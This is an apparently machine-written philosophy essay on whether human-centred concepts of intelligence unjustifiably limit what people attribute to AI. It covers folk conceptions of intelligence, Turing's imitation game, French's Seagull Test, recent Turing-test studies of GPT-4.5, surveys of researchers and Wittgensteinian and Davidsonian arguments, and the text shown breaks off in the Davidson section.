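# Do Human-Centred Concepts of Intelligence Unjustifiably Limit What We Attribute to AI?

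## What makes a concept of intelligence human-centred?

People first learn to recognise intelligence in one another. A concept of intelligence is human-centred, or anthropocentric, if it takes its standard, its tasks or its required mechanisms from human beings. Critics argue that such concepts lead people to underestimate artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers build and train AI systems in ways that have little in common with a human upbringing. Defenders reply that humans are the only undisputed case of intelligence, and that the word might mean anything if it were not tied to that case.

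Most of the argument now concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) explains in *Jagged Intelligence*, an LLM in training receives text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the actual word more probable. Companies usually train the model further on conversations, computer code and human workers' choices between rival answers. The dispute over what to call the result intensified in February 2026, when four academics answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

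### One system, several verdicts

Suppose an AI system proves new theorems, and mathematicians check the proofs, find them correct and build on them. Someone then shows the system a drawing of a tangled rope and asks which of five pegs the rope ends at. Most eight-year-olds can answer by running a finger along the rope. The system confidently names the wrong peg, and does so again on the next drawing. Is this system intelligent?

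The example is invented but not far-fetched. By the time Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, OpenAI's AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A month earlier, in *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had tested six leading models on 85 picture puzzles that involve tracing, counting and comparing shapes. The best model solved 10.6% of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. No children took that test, but *BabyVision* (2026) reports a similar weakness on visual tasks that young children find easy. Particular failures may not last, which is one reason to use an invented system as the example. In *VRIQ* (2026), weaker models averaged 25.8% on puzzles about rotated figures, while the frontier models of 2026 scored between 55.1% and 84.8%. Those frontier models still averaged only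 34.6% on three-dimensional visualisation.

People would disagree about whether an AI system is intelligent if it proves a string of new theorems but has trouble following a rope through a tangled drawing. Some would say it clearly is, because nobody proves a string of new theorems by luck, and trouble with drawings no more cancels the proofs than colour-blindness cancels a physicist's work. Others would say that anything with a real grasp of mathematics could follow a rope, so the proofs must come from something other than intelligence, perhaps from cleverly recombining proofs that humans wrote. A third group would want to know how the system works before judging. Some people also object to the question itself. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Rodriguez Louro and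 Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, which would make it a mistake to compare one machine with one child.

All these people could watch the same demonstrations and agree on everything the system did. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds this pattern in the response to a 2023 paper, whose research team claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad rather than narrow ability) in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as a sign of AGI. If that is right, some of the disagreement is about the concept, and more test results will not resolve it.

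### Four senses of "human-centred"

The complaint that a concept is anthropocentric can mean at least four things. The mildest is that people learned the concept from human cases. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says that we start by understanding intelligence in terms of what we ourselves do. This alone does little to limit how we apply the concept to machines. People learned what flight is from birds and insects, then applied the word to aircraft without requiring them to have feathers. Someone who learned "intelligent" from parents and teachers can likewise apply it to a system that works on problems no human cares about, by methods no human uses, with no human score for comparison. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, recommend a similar approach, in which researchers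 use human abilities to decide what to look for first but don't treat them as conditions that every intelligent system must meet.

A concept can also use humans as the reference point on a scale, as definitions of AGI usually do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote Google DeepMind's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Using humans as a reference point need not imply that the other system works like a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than man, which compares bats with humans on a task that hardly any human attempts and implies nothing about whether their brains work alike. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly points out that people can compare even a radically non-human AI system with humans on reasoning,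 planning or learning.

A concept of intelligence can also be human-centred in its choice of tasks, if it counts only the things humans care about doing. A hospital that wants software to read scans, for example, counts only one task, which is one that humans care about. But it sets the pass mark by the number of tumours missed, regardless of how radiologists score or how the software finds the tumours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about general intelligence is mainly about tasks. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, yet nobody counts this against their intelligence. The tasks and environments that humans favour are a small part of those that an intelligent being could face.

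The most demanding sense requires human-like mechanisms. Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. The table would answer well without being at all intelligent. He concludes that outputs are not enough, and that people attribute intelligence to others when they have good reason to think that those others do something "appropriately similar" to what they do themselves. This requirement need not involve human tasks or human scores. An animal that hunts by sensing electrical fields would qualify if it learned, remembered and planned in roughly the way people do, even if it did badly at puzzles. The requirement leaves open how similar the mechanisms must be, but Maudlin is plainly not asking for a human brain, since he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that had evolved than to a present-day computer.

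People often pass from one of these senses to another without noticing. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, Vannacci (2026) begins with the claim that human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which the concept is reconstructed. He ends with an argument about mechanism. Engineers know that LLMs work by optimising the prediction of text, he argues, so that mechanism already explains their behaviour and there is nothing left for intelligence to explain. Whether or not this argument is good, it doesn't depend on where the concept came from, so a person could accept his claim about origin and still reject his argument about mechanism.

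In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the requirement that an intelligent system have a body as anthropocentric bias. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story finds this puzzling because the definition was already anthropocentric, and Will Conner adds that requiring a body is not the same as requiring a *human* body. Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, reports that the four academics treat humans as the paradigm of general intelligence but separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. The charge of inconsistency is therefore partly mistaken, since one can take humans as the reference point without requiring human anatomy. But Story's objection still applies to the choice of tasks. Some human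 cognitive tasks involve moving a body through the world, and anyone who excludes them needs a reason other than that they are human tasks, since all the other tasks in the definition are too.

How the wrong answer about the rope counts against the imagined theorem-prover depends on the way in which the concept of intelligence is human-centred. If humans are the reference point on a scale, the answer places the system below most children at one task but leaves open how much that task matters compared with proving theorems. If intelligence requires human-like mechanisms, the answer is only a sign that the system may reach its proofs in an unfamiliar way. If the concept is human-centred only in origin, nothing follows from the answer.

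### Two opposite errors

A human-centred concept is not yet a mistaken one. Millière and Rathkopf reserve the word "bias" for reasoning that lacks adequate justification, and they set two biases against each other. *Anthropocentric bias* is holding a non-human system to a human standard without adequate reason for using that standard. *Anthropomorphism* is crediting a non-human system with human traits without adequate evidence. (Many researchers use "anthropomorphism" more neutrally. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) found that studies most often define it as attributing human-like characteristics, mental states or emotions to non-human systems, whether or not the attribution is wrong.)

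Anthropocentric bias usually leads people to underestimate machines, whereas anthropomorphism usually leads to overestimating them. The same person can make both mistakes, for example by hearing real tenderness in a chatbot's condolences and then concluding that it can't do arithmetic because it miscounted the letters in a word. Human standards can also make us overestimate a machine. Mitchell points out that the bar exam and IQ tests rest on unstated assumptions about who is taking them, for instance that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. When an LLM does well on such a test, its score may be much weaker evidence of general ability than the same score would be for a person. So dropping a human standard can lower our estimate of a machine's intelligence as well as raise it.

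Both errors involve inferring what a system can do from what it does. *Performance* is how well a system does on a given test, and *competence* is what it can do under suitable conditions. Either can occur without the other, since a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may fail. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, someone who treats every LLM failure as proof that the model lacks competence commits "auxiliary oversight", and someone who dismisses a successful method because humans do not use it commits "mechanistic chauvinism".

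Such inferences are hard because machines and people differ in *cognitive architecture*, the lasting organisation of memory, attention, perception and learning within which a system processes information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, among other features, how serial or parallel the processing is, how fast it runs and how it monitors itself for errors. In the rope puzzle, a person's gaze keeps returning to the drawing as one guess replaces another. Current models, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, appear to encode the picture once, as a fixed sequence, though a model might still shift its attention within that sequence as it reasons. If a child failed the puzzle, a teacher would have reason to worry about many of the child's other abilities, but the same failure in a system built so differently may not indicate how well it does mathematics.

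### When is a human standard justified?

If bias is a lack of justification, we need a test for when a standard of intelligence is justified. A reasonable test is whether the standard is relevant to the purpose for which someone calls a system intelligent. Applying it means asking what that purpose is and whether a system that fell short of the standard would serve it any worse.

Three people can reach different verdicts on the same system without any of them being biased, because they need different things from it. A mathematician looking for a collaborator can ignore the rope test. An engineering firm that wants its wiring inspected cannot, since Zhang and colleagues list wiring inspection among the uses for the abilities they test. A psychologist who wants a model of how children trace lines should also require a human-like mechanism, because a system that always named the right peg by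 a non-human method would be useless to her.

The test does not favour the critics of human-centred concepts. Mitchell's reasons for studying machine intelligence are that people need to know what they can trust these systems to do and how to supervise them. Supervisors constantly rely on the fact that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but this prediction often fails for AI. So it matters to a supervisor whether a system has a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses, even if the system is very good overall.

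Human-likeness can also matter as evidence. Maudlin gives the analogy of a grocery shopper who can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but can no longer do so after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. He argues that knowing engineers built a system to produce human-like text likewise should change what we conclude from its fluent text. One could accept this and still deny that a human-like mechanism is part of what intelligence is.

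A concept of intelligence can draw on human examples without being human-centred. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that counting the invention of quantum mechanics as a great intellectual accomplishment is not anthropocentric bias, because the theory gave surprising insight into nature and led to semiconductors. These reasons don't depend on humans having done it, so a machine that did as much would deserve the same praise.

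An obvious worry is that anybody can pick a purpose that delivers the verdict they want, and money sometimes depends on that verdict. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 tied some of Microsoft's rights to when OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, with an expert panel to verify the declaration. Aguilera Briones observes that profiting from a criterion doesn't make it false, but does make it less fit to serve as a public standard. He also shows that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. The relevance test cannot rank purposes, but it can require people to state theirs so that others can contest them.

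Another objection is that intelligence is a matter of fact and does not vary with anyone's purposes. Maudlin seems to hold this view, since he treats attributing intelligence as an inference to the best explanation of behaviour. But explaining behaviour is itself a purpose, and it makes mechanism relevant. We would have to learn from the explanation whether the mechanism must also be a *human* one.

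None of this concerns consciousness, meaning whether a system has experiences at all. The theorem-prover might be highly intelligent and feel nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel, may not occur together in AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats whether goal-directed or fluent behaviour supports any claim about consciousness as a separate question.

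### Four claims in one thesis

The thesis that human-centred concepts unjustifiably limit what people attribute to AI consists of four claims, and it fails if any of them fails.

The charge that human-centred concepts unjustifiably limit what we attribute to AI includes the claim that people's actual concept of intelligence is modelled on humans. Evidence about how people use the word can support or undermine this claim. The charge also includes the claim that modelling the concept on humans changes our judgements about machines. A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence on almost any concept, so its failure to qualify does not show that a human-centred concept is responsible. Nor does a human-centred concept automatically exclude machines, since Chen and colleagues took humans as their paradigm and still found general intelligence in current LLMs. A critic therefore has to identify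 judgements that would differ under another concept.

According to the thesis, the difference is also unjustified. Maudlin would grant that knowing a speaker is human changes his verdict, but he calls this proper reasoning from all the available evidence, not bias.

Finally, it includes the claim that a better concept is available. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and propose treating intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Yet they think that listing and weighting all possible tasks without favouring humans is either hopeless or bound to produce many rival, equally arbitrary scores. Someone who accepts both points would give up the human scale without adopting another single scale, and would have to describe the theorem-prover one ability at a time.

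## How do people decide whether a machine is intelligent?

Psychologists can investigate whether people's concept of intelligence is modelled on humans by asking people what they mean by the word and observing how they apply it. They have mostly done this for judgements about other people. Much of the research on judgements about machines measures something close to intelligence, such as creativity or seeming human, so drawing conclusions about intelligence from it requires care.

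### What people mean by "intelligent"

In studies published in 1981, Robert Sternberg of Yale University and three colleagues investigated the folk concept of intelligence, which is what ordinary speakers mean by the word, as shown by how they apply it. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes three experiments. The researchers first approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of unintelligence. Experts and other laypeople then rated these behaviours. In the third experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

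In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) describes how laypeople and experts rated how characteristic various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent person. The team then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings formed three groups. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem, verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well, and social competence included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. The experts' ratings gave a similar result. Sternberg thinks this supports the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that people have a prototype, a mental picture of an ideally intelligent person, and call others intelligent to the extent that they resemble it.

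A picture of an ideal person is obviously human-centred, but it had to be, because the researchers asked about people. We can't tell from the answers whether anyone would use the same picture to judge a dog or a computer. Someone could easily expect social competence from an intelligent colleague but not from a chess program.

If people do apply the prototype to machines, it won't always count against the machines. Suppose the imagined theorem-prover that fails the rope puzzle prints only formal proofs, while a companion chatbot talks warmly about its user's day but can't prove anything. The theorem-prover resembles the ideal person in reasoning logically, but the chatbot does so in conversing well and in much of social competence, so someone who counted resemblances might call the chatbot more intelligent. The emphasis on knowledge in more recent definitions also gives an unusual advantage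 to LLMs, which are trained on a large part of the internet. Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, found this emphasis when they asked about 400 young American adults what being intelligent meant to them.

People also differ in their prototypes of intelligence. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied the Luo people of rural Kenya, who describe intelligence mainly with four words, *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities, and the researchers compared the ratings with the children's school results and scores on Western ability tests. The four concepts appeared to reflect two underlying kinds of competence, one cognitive and one social and emotional. Only ratings of *rieko* correlated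 with test scores and with achievement in English and mathematics. A child could therefore excel at much of what the Luo mean by intelligence without this showing in Western test scores.

Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that Chewa adults in Zambia consider cooperativeness and obedience important to intelligence, and that the Wolof of West Africa expect people of distinction to speak less, whereas Westerners tend to take silence for ignorance. A chatbot that answers every question at length and does as its user asks might impress the Chewa more than the Wolof. They also report that parents from different ethnic groups in San Jose, California, disagreed about how much social skills matter to intelligence. Anyone who complains that people hold AI to "the human standard" therefore has to specify which people's standard they mean.

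### Turing's game and the Seagull Test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way to judge machines without first defining thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and asked instead whether a computer could do well in what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

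In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has found out the rules of a machine's behaviour will feel little temptation to call it intelligent, while someone who hasn't may do so. Typed messages remove one source of prejudice because the interrogator cannot see or hear the machine, but interrogators still have to compare the replies with what they expect a human to write.

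The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that this comparison made the game nearly useless for studying intelligence in general. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on their radar screens. Helicopters, j aircraft, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this Seagull Test. The philosophers reply that failing the test proves nothing, and that they only wanted to be certain that whatever passed could fly. French objects that the test detects only the way seagulls fly, and that Turing's game likewise detects only human intelligence.

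French's argument for this depends on what he calls *subcognitive* questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, before the game, the interrogator asks a sample of people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as hiding places. She then asks both candidates the same questions and identifies as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average. French expected this to expose a computer that had never eaten breakfast or hidden in a pile of leaves. In his view, banning such questions would not help, because ordinary questions about categories and analogies draw on the same associations. Although nobody thinks that the position of the eyes matters to intelligence, enough questions would also, he adds, expose a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees, because it would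 have experienced bicycles and crowded hallways so differently.

French was right that a mind very unlike ours could fail the game and still be highly intelligent. But he also claimed that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass, and this now looks doubtful. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a disembodied computer can answer subcognitive questions with a simple algorithm that uses statistics about text. People write down much of what they associate with cereal and leaves, and an LLM learns from far more text than any one person could read.

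### What the judges asked GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested several systems using Turing's imitation game. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, and randomly assigned them to be interrogators or human witnesses. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human witness and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. They analysed 1,023 games. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, for comparison, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

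When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games. They did so in 36% of games when the model had minimal instructions, compared with 23% for ELIZA. French quotes Turing's forecast that by the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that forecast about 25 years late even without the persona, although interrogators still identified it correctly in most games (64%).

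Very few interrogators asked the kind of question that French had in mind, or even the chess and arithmetic questions in Turing's article. In 61% of the games they made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, and in half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. French's interrogator would have arrived with polling data and fifty or a hundred rating questions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether GPT-4.5 would pass such a test.

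The interrogators were also more often right when they chose a witness because it lacked knowledge, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI would know was probably a person. The instructions for the successful persona likewise described a shy 19-year-old who used slang, usually replied in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. GPT-4.5 thus did better when it concealed part of what it could do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the game measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen call it a test of human-likeness. They deny that superficial tricks explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than the real person beside it. Even if they are right, the interrogators were deciding who was human, and an interrogator who chose GPT-4.5 might have thought it less intelligent than the person.

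People are not very good at recognising humans either. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which each interrogator talked to a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans only 67% of the time. If these verdicts were judgements of intelligence, about a third of the human witnesses would have failed.

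### What people think is essential to being human

Interrogators seem to have looked for humanity in the areas where they expected machines to be weak. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, had noticed that conversations about AI's latest successes tended to turn to what it could not yet do. They investigated whether news about AI makes people place more value on the areas where they expect machines to be weak. In five studies with 5,111 participants, they found that it does, and they named this the "AI Effect".

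The researchers began with 20 human attributes, which Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, lists in full. Ten were attributes that they took AI to share:

- using language, communicating, using logic, doing computations and implementing rules
- remembering things, forecasting the future, recognising faces, detecting sounds and sensing temperatures

They regarded the other ten as distinctive to humans:

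- having culture, relationships, a personality, a sense of humour, beliefs and desires
- being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love

In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for shared attributes and large for distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, Santoro and Monin divided about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The group that read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the other group did. Two further studies examined whether the effect came instead from thinking of a non-human thing as human-like, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.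 In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

This doesn't prove that people redefine intelligence to keep machines out. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being *human*, and someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking that love requires intelligence. The ratings of the shared attributes also count against that interpretation. The researchers had predicted that people who read about AI would play down logic, language and the other abilities that machines had acquired, but those participants didn't. Anyone who wanted to define intelligence to exclude computers would surely start by playing down logic and computation.

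There may still be an indirect connection. Sternberg's participants counted social competence as part of intelligence, so people who come to care more about relationships and personality might also give social competence more weight when judging intelligence. Santoro and Monin did not test this step. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they also point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar. People who now use such systems every day may no longer feel threatened by them.

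### The same picture with a different label

Researchers can look for bias more directly by showing people the same work and varying only what they believe about who made it. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five such experiments by Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon, with more than 1,500 participants. In one, visitors to two art museums looked at AI-generated pictures of suffering people, such as miners and disaster survivors. The researchers told half the visitors that a human artist had made the pictures. Visitors who believed that the artist was an AI program reported less empathy for the people shown. The result was the same when the researchers used human paintings and attributed some of them to AI. In the lobby of an office building, people who thought that AI had painted a scene of disaster survivors were also less likely to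 give part of their payment to charity.

Feeling empathy for a painted miner is different from judging the painter's abilities. Petrova also describes a study by Kobe Millet and colleagues that comes closer to measuring such judgements. They found that people see AI art as less creative, and traced this partly to the belief that only humans can be creative. People who held this belief strongly were more likely to think less of a work because AI had made it.

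A defender of human-centred concepts could answer that the origin of a work is relevant to how creative it is. We admire a climber less on learning that a helicopter carried her to the summit. Similarly, a striking picture might be less of a creative achievement if a program produced it by imitating thousands of others. This reply has some force, but it doesn't justify deciding in advance that nothing a machine does could be creative. It also can't explain all the effects of labelling a work as AI-made. Alwin de Rooij combined nearly 200 results from earlier research and found that knowing AI had made an image affected even how people perceived its colours and brightness, which don't depend on who or what made it.

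### What researchers count as intelligence

Researchers in relevant fields may judge machines differently from other people. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They used mailing lists and social media to recruit people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Most respondents worked at universities, and most of them were in north-western Europe or North America.

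Respondents chose from a list the criteria relevant to their use of the word "intelligence". About 86% chose generalisation, or coping with new types of data and situations, and about 83% chose each of adaptability and reasoning. Only 23% chose having a physical body. None of these criteria mentions humans, yet about 71% of respondents disagreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent. For each of the three most popular criteria, between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked it. Much of the scepticism may therefore reflect respondents' opinions about what LLMs could do in late 2024, before the mathematical results of 2026, and new evidence could change those opinions.

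The researchers also marked which animals and machines on a list they considered intelligent. More of them chose ants than LLM-based systems, and amoebas were the only living things chosen less often than the machines. Resemblance to humans can hardly explain this, since ants don't talk or do algebra. Some respondents may have been impressed by how ants cope with changing surroundings, which would fit the emphasis on adaptability. Others may have been reluctant to call anything intelligent that isn't alive, and several mentioned life or consciousness when Højer and colleagues invited them to add criteria. A preference for living things would also count against machines, but it is not the same as a preference for humans.

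Respondents' views on whether current systems are intelligent varied with their research goals. The 16.2% who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to consider these systems intelligent, while those who studied how technology interacts with society were more likely to disagree strongly. Neither association was large (about 0.21 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Højer and colleagues found no significant link between research goals and the criteria respondents chose, so people with different goals seem to have applied much the same standards and reached different conclusions. Wanting to build an intelligent machine might make someone more likely to consider existing ones intelligent. But the influence could equally run the other way, since someone who already thinks LLMs are intelligent has more reason to believe the goal is achievable.

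### Credit for good conversation

The classic example of people crediting a machine with too much is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It mostly repeated users' own statements back to them, sometimes rearranged as questions, yet people confided in it as though it were a person. In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's astonishment that brief contact with such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to read more understanding or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

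People can attribute minds to things that don't converse with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts a famous experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that evolution favoured seeing too many minds over seeing too few, because an ancestor who failed to notice a predator might be killed, while one who mistook a rustling bush for a predator lost little.

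Fluent language makes the temptation to attribute a mind to a machine much stronger, because until recently almost everything that could keep up a varied conversation was a person. The review introduces the term *linguistic pareidolia* for hearing a mind behind human-sounding words, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, and warns that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think LLMs differ importantly from ELIZA, because the impression of a speaker soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with an LLM. The review replies that better performance might just produce a stronger illusion. But a program that only rearranges its users' sentences, as ELIZA did, cannot keep up a varied conversation for long, so an LLM's success shows that it uses more than ELIZA's method, though this doesn't settle whether it understands.

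Some apparent examples of the ELIZA effect are ambiguous. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who took ELIZA for the human often did so because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. These interrogators were mistaken, but they weren't charmed into seeing intelligence. Placani discusses a comparison in which health professionals rated about 45% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, and fewer than 5% of physicians' answers. She treats this as anthropomorphism, since empathy involves sharing another's feelings. But the health professionals may have been judging only the wording, just as someone can call a letter kind without having an opinion about what its author felt.

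The same caution applies to *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026. Participants readily attributed social intelligence to current AI agents, mainly because of how the agents behave and not because they believed the agents have intentions of their own. If social intelligence means recognising what people want and responding suitably, they may have been right. The survey does not show that the public is more willing than researchers to attribute intelligence to AI, because Mathur and colleagues asked about social intelligence, gave participants a definition beforehand and ran their survey more than a year after Højer's.

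### Which way do the errors run?

We can call a judgement about a machine an error only if we have some independent idea of the right answer, and in a few cases we do. Weizenbaum knew how ELIZA worked, so he could tell that users who felt understood were giving it too much credit. An image's colours are the same whoever made it, so people who perceive them differently because of an AI label are misjudging the work. We have no comparable check on the 71% of researchers who declined to call LLMs intelligent. To decide whether they were wrong, we would have to know what the systems could do and what intelligence requires.

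People clearly make errors in both directions, giving some machines too much credit for intelligence and others too little. One reason may be that they can use humans as a standard in two different ways. They can ask whether a machine resembles an intelligent person, and then a fluent chatbot may get too much credit and a theorem-prover that does not converse too little. Or they can reserve an ability for humans, as Millet's participants did if they believed that only humans can be creative. Someone who reserves intelligence for humans will never give a machine too much credit for it, and no improvement in the machine could change that judgement.

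Researchers could measure these effects on judgements of intelligence itself by giving people the same correct solution to a hard problem, written tersely or in a friendly, conversational style, and attributing it to a person or an AI system. If the AI label lowered ratings of the author's intelligence, that would suggest people were reserving intelligence for humans, or at least demanding more evidence from machines. If the friendly style raised the ratings, people would be giving credit for something irrelevant to solving the problem. None of the experiments above tested both effects together, so we don't know which is stronger when someone knowingly talks to a chatbot.

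## Is the human case part of what "intelligence" means?

If being like a human is part of what "intelligent" means, then refusing to call a computer intelligent may be no more biased than refusing to call a married man a bachelor. Philosophers who defend views of this kind have usually written about thinking, so their arguments apply to intelligence only if intelligence requires thought.

### What behaves like a human being

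In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers the claim that a machine surely cannot think. In his view, the claim reflects how we use the word "think", which we apply only to "a human being and what is like one". He denies that it is an empirical claim that we could check by examining machines. Elsewhere he says that only living human beings, and what behaves like them, can be said to see, hear or be conscious.

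Wittgenstein bases this on a likeness to humans in behaviour, not on a special human ingredient. He suggests looking at a stone and trying to imagine it having sensations. We cannot make sense of the idea, presumably because nothing a stone does could count as wincing or feeling relief. The difficulty vanishes with a wriggling fly, which is hardly human, so the likeness he has in mind can be slight.

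*Men, minds and machines* (1990) says that many expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them, and it puts quotation marks around the verbs in claims that machines "calculate" or "beat" chess masters. But a chess computer of 1990 did little except produce moves, whereas an LLM can explain a move, ask what its user meant and correct a mistake when challenged. If behaviour is what matters, Wittgenstein's remark gives us some reason to apply words like "thinks" to an LLM, even though it does not wince.

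Some of his followers argue that no behaviour would be enough. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, calls it a category mistake to attribute general intelligence to LLMs, because they are not the kind of thing that could have it. On this view, people who assert something take on a commitment, and others can demand their reasons and hold them responsible if they are wrong. When a person uses an LLM, only the person has this standing, and a more capable model would not change that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing.

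This explains why a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations has to answer for them. It is less convincing as an account of intelligence, which we readily attribute to those who lack such standing. A toddler who works out how to open a childproof cupboard is clever, although nobody would hold her to a commitment.

### Thinking that we could interpret

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker from scratch. If a stranger makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit runs past, you might guess that the sounds are about rabbits, but you would be assuming that the stranger believes a rabbit is there. You can't work out what people mean without knowing what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by your own standards and fit together rationally. The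 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes two parts of the principle: *coherence*, the assumption that the speaker is rational, and *correspondence*, the assumption that the speaker's basic beliefs are about the things in the world that cause them.

Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains why Davidson and others consider rationality a condition on having thoughts at all, which would make charity more than a useful way to begin. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers have space in them, and so on. If she lacks too many of these beliefs, we have no reason to say that she is thinking about a gun. Ludwig argues that as we imagine her beliefs and actions becoming less coherent, it becomes less clear that we are imagining an agent.

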